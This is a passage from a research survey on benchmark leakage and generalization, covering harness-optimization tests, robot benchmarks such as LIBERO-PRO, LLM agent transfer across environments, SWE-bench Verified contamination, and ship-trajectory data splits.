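HarnessEvolve lost about three-quarters of its gain on the neutralized version, while CHASE gained more on it than on the original. But the initial harness, which no optimizer had changed, also lost 67 points, probably in part because of the limit on tool use. An agent can open files only six times per task and sees three records each time, so it runs out of attempts sooner when the right documents are harder to find. The result is good evidence that CHASE found a better search strategy, but CHASE's negative Δ is partly due to the initial harness's low score on the neutralized version, which left it much more room to improve.

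On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks with hidden tests, the archived change put tags around the issue text and reversed the order of fields in the tool output. HarnessEvolve's gain over the initial harness fell from 8.57 to 3.81 points, while CHASE's fell from 11.43 to 10.48. This test had only 21 tasks, each attempted five times. HarnessEvolve's gain shrank because it had four fewer successes in 105 attempts and the initial harness had one more. The confidence intervals for the differences between CHASE and HarnessEvolve include zero. CHASE had also selected its harness to withstand this change, which HarnessEvolve was not exposed to.

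A test on new documents is fairer to HarnessEvolve and CHASE, because neither method had been tuned for it. On the sealed OfficeQA questions, HarnessEvolve had the highest score of five methods, 69.3%, and CHASE scored 68.9%. On 90 questions about a separate collection of documents, HarnessEvolve had the lowest score, 24.1%, while the initial harness scored 27.0% and CHASE scored 30.4%. CHASE's lead over HarnessEvolve on these questions has a 95% interval of 0.4 to 12.6 points, but its lead over the initial harness could be due to chance.

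### Robots that repeat what they practised

In robot benchmarks, the shared convention is often the arrangement of the scene. LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, has 40 tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. It mainly tests vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks repeat the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects, scenes and goals, and only slight changes to the objects' starting positions.

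They changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the task itself and the surroundings. Their headline result is that models with success rates above 90% on LIBERO fell to 0.0%. The near-total collapse occurred when they moved objects or changed the task, while the effects of the other changes varied by model. With moved objects, the model π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time in one of LIBERO's four suites of tasks.

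Some of the failures look like replayed movements. When the researchers removed the bottle a robot was supposed to pick up, the arm still reached to where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot still carried out the original task.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,030 tasks altered by changing the camera position, the robot arm's starting pose, lighting, background, image noise, object layout or instruction wording. Moving the camera cut the success rate of the model π0 from 94.2% to 15.8%, and changing the starting pose cut it to 6.6%. Rewording the instructions did less damage on average than most other changes, but this doesn't mean that the models understood them. The model OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one suite with no instruction at all. When the instructions named a different target object, success fell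 almost to zero.

A perturbation can detect memorized movements only if it changes the correct movement. A lookup baseline that replays the training trajectory for a scene would pass every test that only rewords the instruction. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that it would fail when objects swap places or when the instruction names a different object.

### Scores in 2026

The best systems no longer collapse to zero. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a 27-billion-parameter language model that was trained on LIBERO by trial and error, without demonstrations, and reasons in words before each movement. It succeeds 74.4% of the time on the original LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.9% for π0.5, but does much better than π0.5 when the required movement changes. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) and *HABILIS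 Brain 0* (2026) also report success on LIBERO-PRO's hardest changes. The table gives averages over the four suites.

| System | New task in a familiar scene | Objects in swapped positions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, as reported by Tang and colleagues | 0.75% | 20.8% |
| *HABILIS Brain 0* | 21.5% | 18.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | 28% | 27% |
| *Video Prediction Policy 2* | 48% | 42% |
| Tang and colleagues | 57.4% | 57.5% |

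Small differences between rows mean little, because research groups run the benchmark differently. *RageVLA* (2026) notes that the LIBERO-PRO release contains two tests of changed positions, but only one counts on the leaderboard. *SkillWeaver* (2026) generates new starting states for the altered scenes and warns that its success rates may not match those in the original paper.

Scores on LIBERO-Plus are higher. For policies trained without its altered tasks, *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 69.2%, *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.3%, *RoboSeed* reports 80.0% and *StellaVLA* (2026) reports 85.1%. π0.5 scores about 86%, according to the figures in Tang and colleagues, even though it almost never completes a new task on LIBERO-PRO. LIBERO-Plus mostly changes what the robot sees, so a policy can do well on it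 by recognizing a familiar task in altered images. Similarly, *StellaVLA* beat its baseline by 23.5 points when the camera moved but by only 0.1 points when the layout of the objects changed.

### Checking that a changed task is fair

A lower score on a changed task doesn't show reliance on a convention if the change made the task impossible or much harder. The simplest fault is a mismatch between the agent's instruction and the goal being scored. According to *RageVLA*, some programs for running LIBERO-PRO check for the new goal but still give the robot the old instruction, so a robot that follows it fails. Evaluators can prevent this by taking the instruction from the altered task file. *RoboSeed* found conflicting success labels for three LIBERO-Plus tasks, but these could change the overall score by only a few hundredths of a point.

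A known solution shows that an altered task is still possible. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that the correct patches for all 51 of their coding tasks still passed the hidden tests after the change of format. On Syn-Ledger, they recalculated every answer from the altered documents. Zhou and colleagues required their altered robot tasks to be physically feasible, but they don't report that a person or a planning program completed them. Tang and colleagues' model completed many of these tasks, which proves that those tasks are possible, but not that the ones it always failed are.

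Neither kind of check shows that the changed task is equally difficult. Syn-Ledger's neutralized version passed every check, yet the initial harness's success rate fell from four-fifths of the tasks to fewer than one in six. On LIBERO-Plus, which grades its changes by severity, *Leap-VLA* succeeded on 80.4% of tasks at the mildest level and 53.3% at the most severe. The average over all levels therefore depends partly on how many severe changes the designers included.

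Comparing agents can help separate difficulty from memorization. When the task in a familiar scene changed, π0.5 lost 96 points and Tang and colleagues' model lost 17. Greater difficulty alone is unlikely to explain this gap, especially since π0.5 was better at the original tasks. When π0.5 failed, it tended to perform the task it had practised in that scene, which is further evidence of memorization. If the new tasks were merely harder, more of its failures should have been clumsy attempts at the new task.

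Some changes pass all the automatic checks and are still questionable. In the FinanceBench experiment, the archived change added a field to each search result stating that the passage's boundaries had moved by ten lines, although the text and line numbers were the same. All five methods scored lower. An agent that believes its tools could lose points here without using any shortcut. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a valid change can remove a gain that came from a reasonable but brittle edit. They add that whether sensitivity to a change counts as a shortcut depends on what the deployment guarantees. If a company's search tool will always return the same fields in the same order, a harness can safely depend on that order. Evaluators therefore need to know the intended use to decide which conventions to change, just as they do when matching distances.

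A fixed set of changes can also become a new convention. *MemoryVLA++* (2026) scored 73.1% on LIBERO-Plus after training on the original tasks and 82.7% after training that also included LIBERO-Plus data. Robustness to one set of changes may not carry over to another. *RoboRecover* (2026) tests whether a robot can recover when something goes wrong partway through a task. A policy that scored 82.2% on LIBERO-Plus recovered in 52.1% of cases, while one that scored 51.5% on LIBERO-Plus recovered in 54.0%.

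CHASE avoids a fixed list by searching for new changes in each round, but its designers still decide which parts of the benchmark the Challenger may alter. A different benchmark can vary features that nobody thought to list. *HABILIS Brain 0* treats LIBERO-PRO only as a test of robustness to perturbations, because LIBERO-PRO shares LIBERO's underlying benchmark and task families. Tang and colleagues tested their LIBERO-trained model on RoboLab-120, a separate simulated benchmark, where it succeeded in 22.1% of episodes, compared with 5.4% before training. On a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled, it completed 7 of 30 trials, while the untrained model completed none.

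## How far scores fall when LLM agents meet unseen environments

If an agent's skills carried over fully from one environment to another, a random split and a blocked split would give about the same score. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much carries over by training language-model agents in one environment at a time and testing each agent in five.

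### One training environment, five tests

Each agent started as one of two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion or 7 billion parameters, and was trained in one environment by reinforcement fine-tuning. In this method, a model attempts each task several times, and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. All five environments are text-based. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA poses questions to answer with a search engine, TextCraft involves crafting items from the game Minecraft, ALFWorld simulates a household, and BabyAI is a small grid world. The table shows how many percentage points each agent gained over the model before fine-tuning, on new tasks in its training environment and on average in the other four.

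| Training environment | 3B, same environment | 3B, other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
| Average | +50.7 | +3.3 | +41.5 | +3.4 |

The 7B model gained an average of 3.4 points in environments it hadn't trained in, about a twelfth of its gain in the training environment. Most of that 3.4-point gain came from BabyAI, where training in other environments raised its score by an average of 10.6 points. Its SearchQA score did not change, and its ALFWorld score fell by 1.4. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI and TextCraft are easier to transfer to because they require little background knowledge. ALFWorld responds to every invalid action with "Nothing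 happens", which gives an agent new to the environment no hint about what to do instead.

Transfer also depended on what the two environments had in common. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. Training the 7B model on BabyAI instead cut its WebShop score to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%.

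The agents generalized well within an environment. Xi and colleagues sorted tasks into easy and hard ones by how often the untrained 7B model succeeded. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the model's score on hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%, close to the 81.9% it reached after training on both kinds. The gain on hard SearchQA questions was smaller, from 10.4% to 21.1%. A split that held out the hard WebShop tasks would have made the agent look highly general, although every task used the same shop and the same two actions, searching and clicking. These results support the ecologists' advice to block at the level where most of the variation lies, which here is probably the environment rather than the task.

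Agents trained in several environments did well in all of them. An agent trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 86.3% in WebShop and 82.5% in TextCraft, about the same as agents trained in only one of the two. Some pairs worked less well. An agent trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.6% in BabyAI, compared with 88.8% for an agent trained only in BabyAI. Agents trained in all five environments, one after another, scored about the same as an agent trained on a mixture of the five.

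Training on all five environments leaves none to test transfer. The 20 agents trained on two environments in sequence each had three unseen ones, where they scored on average 3.8 points above the untrained model, hardly better than the 3.4 points gained from training on a single environment. The order of training mattered more in some cases. On TextCraft, the agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6%, while the one trained in the reverse order scored 25.0%.

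### When training lowers scores elsewhere

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, distinguish in-domain validation, which uses new tasks from the training environments, from cross-domain validation, which uses environments with different states, actions and rules. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes to targets).

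The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there could hardly have fallen. Liu and colleagues therefore warmed it up first, partly by training it to imitate recorded episodes from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. They then applied reinforcement learning in one environment at a time, repeating each run three times. The table compares the resulting agents with the warmed-up model, in percentage points.

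| Training environment | Change there | Average change in the other three | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

Scores fell in all 12 pairings of a training environment with a different test environment. One figure is uncertain, because Liu and colleagues report the ALFWorld agent's WebShop score as 30.5% in one table and 17.8% in another. Using the lower figure would change the agent's average change in score from −6.7 to −10.9.

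The drops in score partly reflect forgetting. Three of the environments had already appeared in the imitation warm-up, so only Sokoban was held out from all of the fine-tuning. The score there dropped from 14.1% to between 9.0% and 12.0%. Without the warm-up, agents trained in ALFWorld or WebShop scored 14.0% and 12.8% respectively on Sokoban, slightly above the 12.5% they started with. Imitating episodes from other environments had apparently made the model lose its skill at Sokoban more easily.

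Liu and colleagues looked for properties of an environment that predict how well agents trained in it do in other environments. They identified two: the amount of information in each observation, measured in characters, and the complexity of planning, measured by the average number of steps per attempt, with every failure counted as the maximum of 50. SciWorld and Sokoban score fairly high on both. They call this evidence indicative, since it covers only four environments. The ALFWorld agent also improved most on its own tasks, so it might simply have specialized more. To check, they trained the Sokoban agent longer, until it had gained 68.4 points on Sokoban. It still ranked above the ALFWorld and WebShop agents in unseen environments.

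Similarity between environments was a poor guide to how well agents transferred. SciWorld and ALFWorld both involve opening containers and handling objects in rooms, but the Sokoban agent scored 13.0% in SciWorld and the ALFWorld agent 10.0%. A developer who chose a test environment because it looked like the intended one would have expected the ALFWorld agent to score higher.

They then added irrelevant text, such as a remark about the colour of a wall, to half of the training episodes to test the effect of richer observations. The WebShop agent's average success in the other environments rose from 13.3% to 17.7%, close to the 18.0% it had before reinforcement learning. The ALFWorld and Sokoban agents improved by only about one point. Irrelevant text may therefore prevent some of the drop caused by reinforcement learning, but it didn't give the model skills it lacked at the start.

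### Environments the model finds hard to read

An agent can also fail in a new environment because it doesn't understand the notation. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied environments unfamiliar to a model from its pretraining, the initial training on a large collection of text. Unlike Xi and Liu, they trained and tested in the same environment, so their results show how well a model learns an unfamiliar environment.

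Perplexity can measure how unfamiliar an environment is to a language model, because it rises as the model gets worse at predicting the text. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a Sokoban board written as rows of symbols had a perplexity of 164, while guessing at random among the seven possible values of each cell would give 7. Observations from ALFWorld and WebShop, which are mostly ordinary English, had a perplexity of 12 or less.

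Reinforcement learning on Sokoban raised this model's success rate on a single attempt from 16.3% to 25.6%, but lowered the chance that at least one of eight attempts would succeed from 47.3% to 34.0%. The model had become more likely to repeat one approach instead of finding others. The same pattern appeared in FrozenLake, another grid world, but both measures improved in ALFWorld and WebShop.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues then added the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to each observation, which alone raised single-attempt success to 52.7%. When they also trained the model, before reinforcement learning, to describe the current state and predict the next one, single-attempt success reached 59.8% and success over eight attempts rose to 69.5%. On FrozenLake, the coordinates helped much less, raising success from 22.1% to 27.6%, but the full method reached 70.9%.

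Liu and colleagues also replaced the Sokoban grid with coordinates, because training on the grid brought no meaningful improvement. A low score in an unseen environment is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't plan there, unless the evaluator has tried presenting the same information in a more familiar form.

### Training on tens to thousands of environments

One way to narrow the gap is to train on far more environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that developers should optimize an agent's expected performance over a distribution of environments instead of its performance in a fixed world. CoinRun applied the same idea to levels of a single game, but a general agent needs environments with different tools and rules.

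In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) automatically built 1,978 such environments, each with a database and a set of tools. They trained Qwen3 models in them and tested the models on benchmarks built by others. As the number of training environments rose from 0 to 1,978, average success in four test domains rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Most of the improvement came from the first 500 environments.

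Half of the increase came from one domain, web search, where success rose from 7% to 47%. The starting score matches that of the plain 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, so the increase probably includes the effect of 40,000 trajectories from a stronger model, which Dong and colleagues used for imitation before reinforcement learning. After training, the model's score rose from 26.2% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, but only from 2.4% to 8.9% on MCP-Mark, which tests work with tools such as GitHub and Notion.

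The number of environments isn't enough to predict transfer. *Agent World Model* (2026) has 1,000 synthetic environments and reports strong generalization to three outside benchmarks after training only in environments of this kind. Yet when Dong and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version, it beat the plain Qwen3 model on τ²-Bench but not on MCP-Mark or on BFCL, a benchmark of calls to software functions. *EnvFactory* (2026) used only 85 environments, but success on multi-turn BFCL tasks rose as the number of environments increased. These studies differ in test benchmarks, environment quality and training method, so their results can't show how much transfer to expect in general from a given number of environments.

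Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, controlled for some of these differences by choosing environments from a single pool of 200, in which agents receive images as well as text. With computation fixed, adding more types of environment sometimes lowered performance, because each type then gets less training and what an agent learns from one can interfere with what it learns from another.

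They selected 30 environments that covered many abilities with little overlap or interference. They also gave the agents textual help at the start of training and gradually removed it. For an 8-billion-parameter model, success on single-turn tasks rose from 16.0% to 49.9% in the training environments and from 16.3% to 26.5% in held-out ones. Across both model sizes and both task types, the held-out gain was between a quarter and just over a third of the gain in training environments. The share was only a twelfth in Xi and colleagues' 7B results, although the environments and models differ.

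Some tests of generalization don't use new environments. *CrossEnv* (2026) tests agents on new combinations of environments from training, and on workflows of up to 28 tool calls after training on at most 14. The agents improved on the new combinations at all three model sizes. This is useful evidence for an office agent that will combine known applications in new ways, but little evidence of how the agent would handle an application it has never used.

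The models trained in these studies have at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may transfer better. The 27-billion-parameter *MINDFORGE* model improved on seven outside benchmarks, but these all involve software, so they are less varied than a shop, a household and a grid world.

A gap between scores in training and unseen environments measures a failure to transfer and is not in itself leakage. The 7B agent's 92% in ALFWorld is a fair estimate of how it will do on new ALFWorld tasks, and counts as leakage only if someone reports it as a measure of general ability.

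### A benchmark that was already in the pretraining data

In all these experiments, the researchers could choose which environments to leave out of fine-tuning, but they could not control what was in the models' pretraining data. This matters for benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python repositories. An agent receives a description of a bug or feature request, along with the code as it was before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. The repositories, the discussions of the problems and the fixes are all public, so they may be in the pretraining data.

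Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested what models remember before seeing the repository. They gave each model a problem's identifier and a small part of its description, then revealed more of the description in stages. Human experts checked whether the model had produced correct details that weren't yet in the prompt. For every model, the experts found clear evidence of recall on more than 65% of the problems. On more than 18%, the model recalled specific lines of the fix or information about the tests.

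The 18% is stronger evidence of contamination than the 65%, because the 65% includes cases where a model only named the right file or function. A programmer who knows Django, one of the 12 repositories, might also guess the right file from a description of the bug without having seen the fix. If a model did this, it would still be leakage in a test of general programming ability, because the model would have an advantage in Django that it wouldn't have in unfamiliar code.

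Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised the repositories to measure how much this familiarity helps. They reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models, with GPT-5.4-mini falling from 46.8% to 35.6%. Renaming alone lowered the success rates of the three models tested on it by 6.0 to 7.4 points. On one Django problem, an agent found the same fix in both versions but needed 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one.

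They also disguised 110 problems that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and its success rate stayed at 17.3%. This suggests that the disguise mainly removes an advantage from memory. But 17.3% is only 19 problems, so a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been just four or five problems. With numbers this small, we can't rule out that the disguise also makes problems somewhat harder.

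OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. It explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Software engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the description, such as the name of a new function, and so rejected correct solutions. Others checked for features the description never requested.

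OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5, which could see the official fixes, question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. In the strongest cases, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't given away the answers. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identifier.

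The faulty tests make memorization more valuable. If a test requires a function name that the description never mentions, an agent that remembers the name can pass, while one that has never seen the fix will usually fail even if it reasons well. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A higher score could therefore reflect better recall of Django's history instead of better programming.

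### Why a fine-tuning split can't undo pretraining

Suppose a coding agent's score in repository r is

a + p_r + f_r

where a is its general programming ability, p_r is the advantage it gets from having seen r in pretraining, and f_r is any further advantage from fine-tuning on r. A blocked split that keeps r out of fine-tuning makes f_r zero but leaves p_r unchanged. Rearranging the 12 repositories doesn't help, because pretraining may have included all of them. The *MINDFORGE* audit, which covered only the added training data, had the same limitation.

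The split can still measure what fine-tuning added. If an evaluator subtracts the original model's score from the fine-tuned model's score in the same repository, p_r cancels. But this works only if fine-tuning doesn't make the model better at using what it remembers. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks might do that, for example by teaching the model to look for a familiar fix before it examines the code.

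Newer problems remove part of p_r, because a model can't have memorized a fix written after its training ended. Benchmarks such as SWE-rebench keep adding recent problems for this reason. But the model may still know the structure and naming conventions of an old, popular repository. A newly written repository removes this familiarity too, except for what its code shares with older projects.

Only a limited number of new problems appear each month, and some stop being new whenever a model is released with later training data. With 110 problems and a success rate near 17%, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points even if the problems are independent. An evaluator also cannot attribute the whole difference between scores on old and new problems to memorization. GPT-5.4-mini scored 29.5 points lower on the new set than on SWE-bench Verified, but the two sets may also differ in difficulty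 and test quality.

Private repositories can stay unseen for longer if nobody publishes them and the companies running the tested models don't train on the test prompts. OpenAI recommends commissioning new tasks from experts and keeping them private, as it did for GDPval, a benchmark in which trained reviewers grade professional work. This costs more than collecting public bug reports. A company's own private code may also represent its future work better than popular open-source libraries do.

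A benchmark can avoid contamination and still be unsound. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of memorization there. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best success rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% are broken, an agent with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests so lenient that incomplete fixes pass, so passing them doesn't show memorization, but part of the score still measures something other than correct solutions.

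Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with the results of leakage checks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, that subset would have to exclude faulty problems and problems that models can recall, and the recall check would need repeating for each new model.

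## Whether a lower score shows leakage removed or a harder test

When a researcher replaces a random split with a blocked one and the error rises, the increase has up to three parts:

increase in error = A + D + T

A is the advantage the model had under the random split because its training data contained relatives of the test items. D is the extra difficulty of the new test items, which any model would face. T is the effect of training on different data, which may be less varied. Only A is leakage, but the researcher observes only the sum of all three. Ploton and colleagues had to run further checks before they could attribute their low R² to overfitting, and Wadoux and colleagues showed that blocking can overstate a map's error even when a random split is nearly unbiased. To separate the parts, an experiment has to change one and hold the others fixed.

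### Ship tracks split by vessel, date and region

Raisi and Nazarzehi Had (2026), in *Protocol before progress*, ran such experiments on models that predict where a ship will go. Ships broadcast their position, speed and course by radio. The researchers took a month of these broadcasts from Danish waters and another from the US coast off Houston and Galveston, and cut the tracks into six-hour windows. A model receives the first three hours of a window and predicts the rest. They compared four ways of dividing the windows:

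- by vessel, so that no ship is in both training and test;
- by date, with the earliest 70% for training and the last 15% for testing, so that the same ships can be in both;
- at random, so that the same ships, and even overlapping stretches of one voyage, can be in both;
- by region, with training on one side of a line of longitude and testing on the other.

They rebuilt three published models, TrAISformer (7.4 million parameters), AISFormer (8.3 million) and GATransformer (1.8 million), and compared them with a compact model of their own (0.43 million). Since the four test sets aren't equally hard, they divided each model's error by the error of a constant-velocity prediction, which assumes the ship keeps its last speed and course. The table shows these ratios for predictions one hour ahead in Danish waters.

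| Model | By vessel | By date | At random | By region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrAISformer | 0.627 | 0.619 | 0.484 | 4.96 |
| AISFormer | 0.637 | 0.617 | 0.477 | 4.99 |
| GATransformer | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.630 | 2.15 |
| Compact model | 0.790 | 0.784 | 0.773 | 1.94 |
| Constant-velocity error | 3.56 km | 3.13 km | 3.39 km | 3.02 km |

Compared with the split by vessel, the random split lowered the two largest models' relative errors by 23% and 25%, but the compact model's by only 2%. The pattern was similar in the US data. In kilometres, the two large models' errors fell by 24.5% and 27.6%, while the compact model's rose by 3%.

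Splitting by date lowered TrAISformer's error in kilometres by 13% on the Danish data and 2% on the US data. The Danish drop came mostly from the later windows being easier to predict, since the constant-velocity baseline's error also fell, by 12%. Relative to that baseline, TrAISformer improved by only about 1%. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had conclude that the effect of the split depends on the traffic, but they didn't compute the baseline for the US split by date, so the effect may not differ between the two places.

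### Changing the training data but not the test set

Dividing by a simple baseline is a rough correction, because a test set can be hard in ways the baseline doesn't register. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had therefore ran a second experiment on the Danish data, in which the test set never changes:

1. They fixed a set of 1,153 test windows and trained TrAISformer only on other ships.
2. They collected earlier windows from the test ships, excluding any that shared a position report with a test window.
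3. They replaced some of the training windows with these, keeping the total number the same, and trained the model again. They tried a quarter, half and all of the available windows.
4. As a control, they removed as many training windows as the full swap had replaced, and put nothing in their place.
5. They repeated the full swap on another test set of 1,491 windows, this time using windows from the test ships' other voyages.

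The table gives prediction errors in kilometres one hour ahead, averaged over three training runs. For the best-of-16 error, the model draws 16 possible tracks and the scorer keeps the one closest to the real track. Because the scorer uses the real track to choose, this method makes any predictor that varies its guesses look more accurate than it is. Even the constant-velocity error fell from 3.56 to 2.21 km on the main test set when the researchers added random noise to the predictions and scored them this way.

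| Test windows | Training data | Error | Change | Best-of-16 error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,153 | Other ships only | 2.11 | – | 1.029 | – |
| 1,153 | Other ships only, fewer windows | 2.19 | +0.08 | 1.016 | −0.01 |
| 1,153 | A quarter of the test ships' earlier windows swapped in | 1.88 | −0.23 | 0.839 | −0.19 |
| 1,153 | Half swapped in | 1.85 | −0.26 | 0.833 | −0.20 |
| 1,153 | All swapped in | 1.82 | −0.29 | 0.815 | −0.21 |
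| 1,491 | Other ships only | 2.11 | – | 0.955 | – |
| 1,491 | Windows from the test ships' other voyages swapped in | 1.88 | −0.22 | 0.806 | −0.15 |

The standard errors of the changes in the fourth column are between 0.02 and 0.05 km, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement. Differences in difficulty can't explain it either, because each comparison uses a single test set, and the amount of training data can't because it stayed the same in the swaps. The experiment therefore shows that TrAISformer predicts a ship better after training on that ship's other tracks, and that a split with the same ships in training and test gives it this advantage. A quarter of the available history produced most of the gain.

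The full swap lowered the error by 14%, less than the 23% from the random split. Part of the gap may come from overlapping windows, which the experiment excluded. Training windows start an hour apart and last six hours, so under a random split a test window can share five-sixths of its track with a training window. The split by date also puts the test ships' earlier windows in training, yet it improved the relative error by only 1%, which is harder to reconcile with the 14%. The last days of the month may have been harder in a way the constant-velocity baseline doesn't reflect, or may have included many ships that were absent earlier.

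The experiment also does not show what the model learned. TrAISformer's input contains only position, speed and course, not the ship's identity, so it probably learned the routes these ships follow. Replacing them with other ships on the same routes would show whether the individual ship matters. A port that tracks the same ferries every day would have the same advantage in practice, so for that use it would not be leakage.

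An evaluator could test a coding agent in the same way, by fixing a set of test tasks from one repository and replacing some of the training tasks with other tasks from that repository. The main obstacle is the compute needed for retraining. The whole ship study took less than two days on one consumer graphics card, but repeatedly fine-tuning a large language model would take far more compute.

A matched control also helps when a model uses information about its surroundings. GATransformer uses the positions of nearby ships, and even under the split by vessel, 73% of a test ship's neighbours are training ships. Removing them would prevent any leak through them but also leave the model with far fewer neighbours. The control used by Raisi and Nazarzehi Had was therefore to remove the same share of neighbours at random. The average error over three hours was 3.86 km with all neighbours, 3.84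 km with random removal, and 3.79 km with the training ships removed, so they found no leak. GATransformer did equally well without the component that processes neighbours, which explains why training ships among the neighbours made no difference.

### A held-out region that one model could not represent

The split by region increased error by far the most, but these increases are weak evidence about leakage. On the US data, TrAISformer's error rose from 2.2 km under the split by vessel to 24.6 km under the split by region, while the compact model's rose from 2.8 to 3.8 km.

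The difference comes from how the models represent position. TrAISformer divides longitude into bins 0.01° wide and learns a separate set of numbers for each. The split follows a line of longitude, so 99.9% of the longitude bins in the test inputs never occur in the training data, and the numbers for those bins are still essentially random. This is an extreme case of a problem Roberts and colleagues warned about, in which a split removes whole ranges of a predictor from the training data. The compact model describes each position by its offset from a reference point in the same window, and these offsets are much the same on both sides of the line.

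TrAISformer's original score of 2.2 km came from ships absent from training, which is evidence against treating the whole increase to 24.6 km as leakage and the original score as almost entirely memorization. The 24.6 km is still a fair warning to anyone who plans to use the model in new waters, and it suggests that the remedy is to change how the model represents position.

The compact model did worse in Denmark, where its error rose from 2.8 to 5.9 km, almost twice that of the constant-velocity prediction. Passenger ships there make up 34% of the windows on the training side and 6% on the test side, while fishing vessels go from 13% to 36%. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had didn't measure how much of the increase comes from this difference in traffic.

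### Models of different capacity

A random split that only made the test easier should help models of every size, while one that lets models memorize should help larger models more, because they can store more. The compact model and TrAISformer differ in design as well as size, so Raisi and Nazarzehi Had also trained TrAISformer at five sizes. The table again shows errors relative to constant velocity in Danish waters.

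| Parameters | By vessel | At random | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 0.682 | 0.610 | 11% |
| 3.2 million | 0.636 | 0.535 | 16% |
| 7.4 million | 0.627 | 0.484 | 23% |
| 16.5 million | 0.647 | 0.388 | 40% |
| 57.4 million | 0.658 | 0.219 | 67% |

Model size made little difference on new ships, but under the random split the largest model had about a third of the smallest one's error. A developer who relied on the random split would choose the model with 57.4 million parameters, although the one with 7.4 million does slightly better on new ships. The largest size had only one training run per split, but the trend is clear without it.

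Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, found the same pattern with antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that kill microbes or stop their growth. They predicted each peptide's potency with a linear model and a small neural network, using the same amount of training data for each split. With a random split, the correlation between predicted and true potency was 0.664 for the network and 0.599 for the linear model. When they kept similar peptides on the same side of the split, the correlations fell to 0.505 for the network and 0.516 for the linear model, so the network no longer scored higher.

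Lavertu and colleagues attribute the whole drop in score to leakage, but they didn't test whether peptides without close relatives are harder to predict. The network also lost its lead over the other model, which is better evidence of leakage than the drop itself, because difficulty that affects both models equally would leave the lead unchanged.

### Driving datasets that return to the same streets

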